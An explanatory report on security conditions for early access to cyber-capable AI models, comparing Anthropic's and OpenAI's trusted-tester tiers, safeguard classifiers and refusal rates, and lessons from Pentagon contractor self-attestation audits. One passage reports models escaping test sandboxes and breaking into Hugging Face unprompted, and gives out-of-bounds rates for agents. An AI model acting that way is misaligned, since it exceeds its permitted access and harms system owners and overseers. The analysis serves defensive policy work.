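# Security requirements for early access to dangerous-capability AI models

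## What is trusted-tester status, and why does it come with conditions?

A trusted tester is a person or organization that an AI developer gives early or less restricted access to a dangerous-capability model. Such a model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or developing biological weapons. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built programs that give this access to people who defend computer systems. Their conditions cover the applicant's identity, the security of accounts and systems, logging of testers' activity, limits on use, and readiness for incidents.

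Some of these conditions are objective requirements, which specify in advance the evidence that decides whether an applicant passes, so independent reviewers should reach the same answer. Others allow a discretionary trust judgement, which rests on the reviewer's overall view of the applicant. The hard question in designing such a program is how far objective requirements can replace this judgement.

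Approval covers one field at a time. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for instance, a security professional gets looser cyber safeguards, while the biology research safeguards stay in place.

### What the models can do and what holds them back

Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker can take advantage of using code called an exploit. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take rare skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools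 had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the computer.

Seven months later, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). That was more than five times the count from a July study with an earlier model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the top level of its scale for dangerous capabilities, and had rated its predecessor "High", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

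OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes two mechanisms that keep much of this capability from ordinary users. Developers train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. They also run safeguard classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block or flag whatever they classify as harmful. Because the two are independent, a developer can immediately switch off a classifier for one customer without changing the model, but removing a trained refusal requires training a different version.

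Ordinary users can still do security work under both mechanisms. Anyone can ask Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known issues or sort through security alerts. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, have little or no defensive purpose and stayed blocked even for approved users. High-risk dual-use work serves defense or research but uses the same techniques as an attack. Anthropic blocked it by default too, but defenders could apply to have the block lifted.

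### What a tester gets instead

Some trusted testers get a model before others do. The first users of Claude Mythos Preview had a model that Anthropic did not plan to release to the public at all. Other testers get the same model as everyone else but with fewer blocks, or a specially trained model, such as those in OpenAI's Cyber series. GPT-6 Cyber combines all three, since it is specially trained, refuses less, and went to a select group of approved customers before the rest.

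In August 2026, OpenAI had two levels of access for testers. Daybreak Blue provided the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its system-level safeguards, and Daybreak Red provided a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large difference between the two on an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login and raising a user's privileges on a system.

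| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers changed the figure by half a percentage point, because the model's trained refusals were already blocking nearly all the requests of this kind that got blocked. Blue may still be useful to defenders, since the test left out the tasks it is meant for, such as malware analysis and investigating a break-in, which the classifiers had been hindering.

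A more permissive model is not necessarily more capable. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. But by November, GPT-6 Cyber outperformed OpenAI's general model on most cyber tasks, even where the general model did not refuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). The conditions on that model therefore control access to greater ability as well as fewer restrictions on use, and their failure would do more harm than it would have in the spring.

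Despite the name, most trusted testers are defenders who want to use the model to make software safer. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used the company's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

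An evaluator, by contrast, studies the model and reports on its risks. When OpenAI gave an earlier Cyber model to banks and security firms in April 2026, it separately gave it to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to assess the model's abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The two roles overlap somewhat, because developers also learn from how defenders use a model. But an evaluator may need to make requests that a defender has no reason to make, including attempts to defeat the safeguards, so usage limits that suit a bank's security team could prevent an effective evaluation.

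### Why the request is not enough

Suppose a security team installs the fix for a newly published flaw in the software behind its company's website. The most direct way to check that the fix works is to write an exploit for the flaw and try it. An attacker looking for companies that have not yet installed the fix needs the same exploit, and can ask an AI model for it in the same words.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the response to such a request at three levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 blocked it or offered safer substitutes, such as a scanner that checks which version of the software is installed. For a verified defender, the same model wrote a working demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it against. The next request was to run the exploit on a live website. The verified defender's model declined and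 offered to help check systems the user owned, while the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool for the live target and tested it on a local test system.

Those requests don't show who owns the website. The user could claim ownership, but an attacker could do so just as easily. Telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation: who is asking, whether they control the target, and whether someone with authority over it agreed to the test. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

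A classifier that sees only the text of a request can't tell defenders from attackers, so it will either block some defenders or help some attackers. For much of 2026, defenders were often blocked, and in August Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

A developer can avoid the problem for some users by giving them the model's results without the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can steer it. Someone who receives only a suggested patch from a scanning product cannot ask for an exploit instead. This seems right, and the approach would serve a hospital that wants its software fixed. But it does little for a firm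 that carries out authorized break-in attempts, because the firm needs the exploit. Such users need the model itself, so the developer needs a way to tell defenders from attackers.

### How the programs developed

*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on practice hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. After this rise, the company began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, which gave easier access to users who passed identity checks. Teams that wanted still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program.

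Anthropic's program was narrower. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became widely available or reached malicious actors. A week later OpenAI announced that it would extend its own program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted the two rollouts and quoted OpenAI's Fouad Matin as saying that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

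In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 already taking part. Each new organization had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organizations where losing control of the code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. General release still had to wait for safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

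On August 10 OpenAI reorganized its program into two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Red, each with its own permitted uses, models and conditions. On October 6 Anthropic similarly reorganized its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which had until then offered a single level of access to Anthropic's less powerful models. The CVP now has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's members move into the most restricted tier. Google has also begun offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, through its Fairwind Program.

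In April, Anthropic had few enough launch partners to list in one sentence. By autumn, independent researchers unknown to the company could apply online, so the conditions matter much more.

### Four ways access can go wrong

The most obvious risk is that an attacker applies while posing as a defender. Identity proofing, which confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, addresses part of this risk. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and organizations for a business registration number. But a verified identity reveals little about an applicant's intentions, so applicants for the higher tiers are also asked for evidence of past security work.

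A developer can also approve the right person and still have someone else use the account, because the tester's credential was stolen or shared. Stricter identity checks would not prevent this. Preventing theft requires account security, especially phishing-resistant authentication, which is a sign-in method that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1, 2026, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts automated requests only from networks approved in advance. Sharing is harder to stop, since a tester can hand a colleague the hardware key along with the password. Anthropic caps the number of users in its two upper tiers, which at least makes a shared account easier to notice.

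Another risk is the rogue insider, an employee of an approved organization who uses genuine access for a private purpose. This person passes the identity check and signs in properly. Background checks may screen out a few, but for the rest the developer depends on logging and on someone reading the logs, which is why the CVP requires data retention by default. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request, so it would have no record to examine afterwards. Logs mostly help after misuse has happened, so limits on use matter here too, since they block some activities for every tester, including the insider.

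The remaining failure occurs when an honest tester gives a task to an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own through software tools, and the agent goes outside that task. Even complete knowledge of the applicant is little protection against this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environments in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI has since acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Eric Wallace, a researcher there, told reporters that people worry about a repeat while testing their own company's systems.

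To keep agents in bounds, the conditions limit use, in particular by requiring a written list of the systems an agent may touch and technical barriers around everything else. Better training also helps. In OpenAI's tests, run without the safety instructions that accompany the released model, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor. That is still about seven runs in every ten thousand, and a security team running agents around the clock could reach ten thousand runs fairly quickly. The rate on real networks could also be higher or lower than in tests. Testers therefore also need to be able to stop an agent quickly and tell the developer and the owner of the affected system what it did.

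## What makes a security requirement objective, and how can it be checked?

A condition can sound precise and still leave the result up to the reviewer. If a developer requires "a mature security program", two reviewers could read the same application and disagree about whether it passes. To find where they would disagree, it helps to break a requirement into five parts:

- the condition, meaning what has to be true
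- the evidence that the developer accepts
- who checks the evidence
- how often they check it
- what happens if the applicant fails

For example, Anthropic's Defense Access tier requires API keys to expire within seven days. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to the developer's servers to identify the customer, and anyone who copies it can use that customer's access. The condition is a number, and the evidence is the expiry date in Anthropic's Console, the website where customers manage their keys, so the applicant has nothing to send. Anthropic's software does the checking, and the check recurs because each key expires within a week. The consequence is also automatic, since Anthropic keeps a workspace (the unit to which a customer assigns access) inactive until it meets the requirements. From December 15, 2026, the tier will stop allowing API keys in the Console, which is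 stricter and just as easy to check.

One factor OpenAI weighs when deciding what Daybreak access to give is "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software could argue that this describes them, and so could a national bank. OpenAI's published terms contain no threshold or list of evidence for deciding which has the better case.

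Most clauses fall somewhere between these two.

| Clause | Program | Fixed in advance | Left open in the published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| API keys expire within seven days | CVP, Defense Access | All five parts | Nothing |
| No more than 75 approved users | CVP, Red Team Access | All five parts; going over the limit cuts off every workspace | Nothing |
| Automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber come from a listed network | Daybreak Red | Condition, evidence and consequence | Which networks belong on the list |
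| Full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams | CVP, Red Team Access | Condition and evidence | Whether a member gets in |
| A recent public credit for finding a vulnerability | CVP, Red Team Access | The kind of evidence | How recent, and how serious a vulnerability |
| Background checks | CVP, Red Team Access | That the applicant must attest to them | What the checks cover and which results disqualify |
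| Public evidence of the team's work, such as conference talks | CVP, Red Team Access | Some examples | How much, and how good |
| Ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem | Daybreak | Nothing | All five parts |

The FIRST row shows why calling a whole clause objective can mislead. Membership is a yes-or-no fact that anyone can look up, but Anthropic warns applicants that matching one of its listed profiles does not guarantee approval. The clause's condition and evidence are therefore objective, but its consequence is at Anthropic's discretion. After approval, Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so a tester may know exactly which rule it broke but not how much access, if any, it will lose.

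### Objective is not the same as strict or relevant

OpenAI requires individual applicants for Daybreak to be at least 18. That rule is objective, but nearly every applicant passes, and age has little to do with whether someone will misuse the model. Anthropic is strict about access to its Specialized Access tier, reviewing each organization in depth with the US government, but an applicant cannot tell beforehand whether it will pass.

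A requirement can be objective without being very relevant to the risk. Anthropic asks smaller testing firms that lack the usual credentials to provide a business registration at least one year old. This stops an attacker who set up a shell company last month, but not one who planned ahead or bought an older company. The seven-day limit on keys is more relevant because it addresses theft directly. It is only a partial defense, though, since a thief who copies a key on its first day has most of a week to use it, which is a long time with a model that writes exploits quickly. A one-hour limit would be stricter and more relevant, but no more objective.

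Some of the most relevant facts are hard to put in objective form, such as whether the owner of a system agreed to a test. For in-house teams, Anthropic relies on the applicant's confirmation that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance.

A developer that wants objective requirements risks picking whatever is easiest to measure. It seems better to start from a failure, such as a stolen credential, work out which condition would prevent it, and only then look for evidence that two reviewers would interpret the same way.

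### Ways of checking, from weakest to strongest

How a developer checks a condition often matters more than its wording. The US defense department's assessment center, DIBCAC, ranks its methods by how much confidence they deserve. In a briefing, DIBCAC (2020) rated a contractor's self-assessment "basic", a document review "medium", and over-the-shoulder validation, in which assessors see the controls for themselves, "high". The trusted-tester programs also use public registries and technical enforcement.

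Self-attestation, the applicant's own signed statement that it meets a condition, is the easiest check to carry out. Anthropic uses it for most of the security controls it asks of organizations, including background checks and limits on where testers' machines can connect. It helps because someone has to read the list, may notice that a control is missing, and has to sign the answer. A false answer also gives the developer a clear reason to revoke access. Self-attestation doesn't catch applicants who lie, or those who sincerely believe that every account requires a second factor but have forgotten the one created for a contractor two years ago.

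Documents take more effort to fake, and a reviewer can examine their date, scope and issuer. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access can submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. For both, outside auditors examine how an organization manages security. But the certificate may cover a different office or product from the testers' own. Anthropic also accepts redacted test reports, which lack some of the details that would help a reviewer spot a fake.

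A public registry lets the reviewer check a credential without relying on the applicant's copy. Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory or the issuer's page, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's name. Checking a registry catches forged credentials, and expired ones if the registry is up to date. However, a registry entry mostly records standing or past work. A firm with an impeccable listing may still have weak passwords, and a capable researcher may not appear in any registry.

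An independent audit can compare the written policy with what people actually do. For example, the auditor can choose an account and try to sign in without the second factor. But audits are slow and expensive, and their results go out of date. A company can switch off a control the day after it passes, and under a three-year cycle the next auditor might not notice for almost three years.

Technical enforcement means that access stays off until the required setting is in place. It works equally well against lies and honest mistakes because it doesn't rely on the applicant's view of its own security. OpenAI, for example, verifies an organization's required security setup before the organization's staff can use GPT-6 Cyber. But a developer can enforce only what its own systems can detect. Anthropic can tell when a key expires, but not that a tester has pasted it into a group chat. OpenAI can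 confirm that a request came from an approved network without knowing who was at the keyboard. Neither can detect whether a background check was done. The strongest method therefore covers the fewest conditions, and developers have to use weaker methods for the rest.

Developers can also combine methods. Anthropic asks Defense Access applicants to attest that they replace their keys every seven days, and also enforces that limit in the Console, so a wrong attestation does little harm.

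### What auditors found behind contractors' attestations

US defense contracting provides a long record of how self-attestation works. Many contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data with a military use. To protect it, they must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a company bids for a contract, it attests that it complies or will comply.

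From 2018 to 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general published five audits that assessed 29 contractors between them. DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) brings the results together:

| Weakness | Audits that found it, out of five |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication or strong passwords not enforced | 4 |
| Vulnerabilities not found or fixed in good time | 4 |
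| Information not protected on removable media | 4 |
| Activity reports not generated and reviewed | 3 |
| Systems not scanned for malicious code | 2 |

The first and fourth rows concern secure sign-in and logging, which are also among the main conditions for trusted testers. The auditors consistently found that contracting officials had no process to check whether contractors complied. They made 116 recommendations, 24 of which were still open in October 2023, including some made about four years earlier.

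These figures count audits, not companies, so they don't mean that four in five contractors lacked proper sign-in controls. The auditors also didn't choose a representative group. For the 2019 audit, which produced 80 of the recommendations, DoD OIG drew a nonstatistical sample. The audits can't provide an industry-wide failure rate, but they show that basic failures persisted for years under a system of signed statements that officials did not verify.

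More recent evidence comes from contractors, which score their own compliance. A company gets the full 110 points only if it meets all 110 requirements. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in a 2026 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, the average score was 51, and 1% of contractors considered themselves fully ready for an assessment. The share with high confidence in their readiness had dropped from 94% in 2024 to 65%. A different survey, of 273 contractors, found much more confidence. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*, 96% believed that their self-attested score would withstand review, but only 60% reported having a current score on file. At least a third of the companies were confident about a score without reporting a current one. Kiteworks also sells to this market, and neither survey replaces an audit,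 but companies trying to make themselves look good would be unlikely to report low scores and doubts.

Outside assessors seem to find problems that companies miss. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that 63% of surveyed contractors that had been through a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt. More than a third did not report passing the first time, although 97% had used an outside adviser or service provider to prepare.

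Attestation is a stronger check when lying is expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the damages, plus a penalty for each claim. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced that two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed the government while knowingly failing to meet cybersecurity requirements. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) describes this as the largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act so far. The alleged false claims ran from January 2018 to October 2024, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), and the settlement followed a whistleblower's lawsuit.

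The threat of a large penalty may deter some companies from making false attestations, but catching one that does can take years and may depend on an insider coming forward. AI developers have a weaker deterrent because the Act concerns government money. A false attestation to Anthropic or OpenAI would normally fall outside it, leaving the developer to revoke access or use whatever remedies the contract provides.

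### Why the Pentagon added outside assessment, and why it stopped

After the 2019 audit, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), as GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts. GAO is the audit office of the US Congress. For most contractors, CMMC left the security requirements as they were and changed who checks them. The design, after revisions in 2021 and 2024, had three levels:

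| Level | Requirements | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The company | Every year |
| 2 | 110 | The company, or an accredited outside firm if the information is defense-related | Every three years |
| 3 | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors | Every three years |

At every level, a company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A Level 2 self-assessment lapses if the company misses this affirmation, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, and a company without the required status cannot win the contract.

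The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessment. The second would have brought in the outside assessors a year later, but on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended it and set up a task force to reform the program. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves, and the government still does some assessments. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that a September 3 memo directed contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements. The pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on November 18. By then the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

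The Pentagon's stated reason was cost, especially for small businesses. GAO gives official estimates from 2021 of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company testified that it had been quoted just under $200,000. That quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee, and a company that already complied with the 110 requirements would presumably need few repairs. Some of what contractors count as the cost of an audit is therefore the cost of meeting requirements they had already attested to meeting.

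Assessment capacity was also a problem. Smith (2026) reports in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, and that there were 92 authorized assessment firms in December 2025. If each contractor needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day.

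Outside assessors need checking too. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed 11 of these assessment firms and found that the accreditation body, The Cyber AB, had authorized all of them without adequately verifying that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead. The audit attributes this to the Pentagon's lack of a process for checking The Cyber AB's work. The Cyber AB has told the task force that self-attestation failed and that nothing can replace third-party verification. It has an obvious interest in saying so, though the earlier audits support its claim that self-attestation failed.

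Some large contractors still want the outside check. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm whose staff include certified assessors, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

A trusted-tester program has fewer members to assess, but it also works faster. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and on Red Team Access applications in two weeks, which leaves no time for a new audit. Accepting audits that a company has already had, as Anthropic does with SOC 2 reports, avoids the delay but means relying on an assessment designed for another purpose. A new audit makes more sense for the most restricted tier, which has few organizations and where reviews are already slow.

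### Paperwork and continuous tests

Requirements of this sort are often criticized for rewarding good paperwork over good security. The ILC settlement partly supports this criticism. Three of the five kinds of failing that Steptoe lists concerned missing documents, plans or assessments, and Legal 500 notes that the government did not allege a specific attack or breach. But one of the missing documents was a plan describing each system's contents and connections, and it is hard to protect a system without knowing these.

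The objection is strongest against checks that are done once and then become outdated. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has similarly argued that CMMC should be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

Some conditions on a checklist can be tested continuously. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already offers defense contractors two free services that do this. One scans the internet-facing parts of a company's network, and had more than 1,300 participants in August 2025. The other imitates an attacker's actions inside the network, and had more than 500. An AI developer could require its testers to enroll in something similar, and would then learn of a newly exposed server in days instead of at the next assessment. GAO cautions that the NSA's services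 help with only some of the CMMC requirements, and only partially.

Some requirements that sound like paperwork can be turned into tests. In a June 2026 opinion piece for TechRadar, an engineer argued that admission to a restricted AI program is no evidence that a customer is ready to use the model safely, and proposed five questions for companies to answer before connecting one to their systems. One is whether the company can cut off the model's access and preserve the evidence within a defined time, using logs that the model cannot reach. A timed drill can establish this in a way that a written plan cannot. The piece is addressed to customers, but a developer could also ask them for the result of the drill.

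Continuous testing works for conditions that leave a trace in a computer system, such as key lifetimes, sign-in settings and exposed servers. It won't reveal whether a company checked its employees' backgrounds or whether a client agreed to a test. For those, the developer needs documents and signed statements, and someone to call clients occasionally to confirm that they agreed.

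## Who can qualify today, and with what proof?

Most applicants have to prove they qualify with documents and public records, and developers differ in how much they publish about which evidence they accept. For the CVP's Red Team tier, Anthropic lists the proofs it accepts from each kind of applicant. OpenAI publishes who may apply for Daybreak and the general factors it considers.

These rules change every few weeks, so it matters when each page was updated. Anthropic's CVP help page is dated October 6, 2026, but it lists Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out later. OpenAI's help pages show only how long ago they were updated. The Daybreak page covers GPT-6 Cyber, so it describes the program as of November 2026 or later. Without dated versions, a rejected applicant would have trouble showing what the rules were on the day they applied.

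### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative enough to block most cyber work. Each tier of the program lifts some of those blocks.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, building detection tools, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals |
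| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, imitating attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing firms, and red teams inside companies and governments |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations whose work requires such tests |

A red team attacks an organization's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

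Testers can do much more with Red Team Access than with Defense Access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations. Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test measured attacks, so it doesn't show how well Defense Access serves someone investigating a break-in.

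Anthropic asks for much less proof at the Defense tier. An organization verifies its business, describes its security work and attests to two account controls. It doesn't need a certificate or a client reference. Individuals can qualify too, including open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' products.

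To qualify for Specialized Access, an organization has to show that it is authorized to test critical systems and describe the work it cannot do under Red Team Access. Anthropic directs most operators of critical infrastructure to Defense Access because they mainly need to protect their own networks, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access. Project Glasswing's members move into this tier, which has the fewest blocks, and need no new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic chose them before it published these criteria.

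### The proofs for Red Team Access

The published list is most detailed for Red Team Access, where the proof depends on who is applying.

| Applicant | What it must provide |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the company's security program; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test; one proof of the team's skill |
| Government red team | The same, except for the proof of a security program |
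| Testing firm | One of: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full FIRST membership, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of these | All of: a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and evidence of client work from the last 12 months |

To prove that its company has a security program, an in-house team can submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report, or evidence of a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. These forms of proof vary a lot in strength. For example, the company writes its own annual report, although a listed company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors there. To prove its skill, the team can submit individual certifications, public research,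 or a redacted report of an internal test.

A company that hires an outside firm to do its testing can't apply on the firm's behalf. Anthropic tells the testing firm to submit its own application, which makes sense because the firm's staff would use the model.

### What each credential shows

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, an organization decides which of its activities to cover, lists the risks to them and chooses controls to address those risks. An outside body then audits the result. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between. A certificate is decent evidence that somebody at the organization is responsible for security and keeps records of it. It is weaker evidence that any particular control is in place, because an organization can leave controls out if it justifies the decision.

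For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. (A Type I report covers only their design, on a single date.) The report contains the auditor's opinion and a list of the failures the auditor found, rather than a simple pass, although people often call SOC 2 a certification. A company can truthfully say it has a report even when the report is unflattering, so a reviewer who only checks that the document exists learns very little.

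Both credentials concern how the company looks after information. A company could hold both and still have an unskilled red team, or one that is careless about which systems it attacks, which is presumably why Anthropic asks in-house teams for separate proof of skill.

CREST is a nonprofit body for the security testing industry, and Anthropic's list includes two of its credentials. A firm becomes accredited after CREST reviews how it runs tests and protects client data, while an individual becomes a CREST Registered Tester by passing an exam. Firm accreditation seems the most relevant credential on the list because it covers the kind of work Red Team Access permits, though it can't guarantee that every employee is competent or honest. Anthropic also accepts two government-backed equivalents, CHECK for firms that test British public-sector systems and FedRAMP 3PAO status for firms that assess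 cloud services used by US agencies.

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, admits a team as a full member after existing members vouch for it. Membership shows that other professionals know the team and consider it real, which a shell company would find hard to fake. But incident response means dealing with break-ins after they happen, so a team can be very good at it without ever having carried out an authorized attack.

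Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalog that gives each known software flaw a number. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and a record can credit whoever found the flaw. A credit shows that the finder reported a flaw that the authority accepted as genuine. It doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that the finder would behave well with a more powerful tool.

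Credit for finding a vulnerability is also easier to earn than it used to be. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the public model Claude Fable 5.1 can find vulnerabilities with it but not develop exploits. Someone with modest skills could therefore use a public model to find a flaw, report it, and cite the credit when applying for a less restricted model.

A testing firm can meet the listed requirements with one recent CVE credit in its own name. Those requirements set no minimum age, so a company registered last month could meet them. The one-year rule applies only to firms that have neither a credit nor any of the other listed proofs. Anthropic still verifies the business and can refuse it, but stopping a shell company would depend on the reviewer's judgement. Applying the one-year rule to everyone who relies on a CVE credit would close the gap, though it would delay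 some experienced people who have just started a company.

### A four-person firm applies

Suppose a testing firm with four staff registered as a business two years ago and has no accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE Numbering Authority status. One of its testers has a CVE credit from an earlier job, but the record names the tester, and Anthropic wants the proof in the firm's name. So the firm has to use the row for smaller firms and supply all four items.

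| Required item | Can the firm prove it? |
|---|---|
| Business registration at least one year old | Yes, from the official business register |
| Public information about its testing services | Yes, if its website describes them |
| At least two testers with offensive security certifications | Only if two of its staff hold one |
| A redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months | Yes, if it has had a client in the past year |

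The first two items are easy to satisfy. Anthropic accepts a page on the firm's own website as proof of the second, and an applicant could write that page the day before applying.

The certifications are the most likely obstacle. The firm has no accreditation, but its employees may still have passed exams. For in-house teams, Anthropic gives OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester as examples. OSCP tests practical skill, since candidates spend about a day breaking into machines on a practice network and then write a report. If only one of the four staff has a certification, the firm doesn't meet the row's requirements, however good the other three are. A second person would have to study for an exam, which could take months. A bank's in-house team can submit conference talks or a redacted report instead, but the row for smaller firms doesn't offer that option.

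The firm can choose among three documents for the last item. A client reference is probably best, since the reviewer can contact the client. The firm's contract may forbid sharing a test report, even a redacted one.

The firm must also attest to six security controls, including background checks, and apply from a Claude Console or Enterprise account. A business of four might well use a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access.

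Anthropic may turn down a firm even if it has everything a row requires. High demand has pushed reviews past the two-week target, but a firm that qualifies for Defense Access can use that while it waits. If refused, the firm can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

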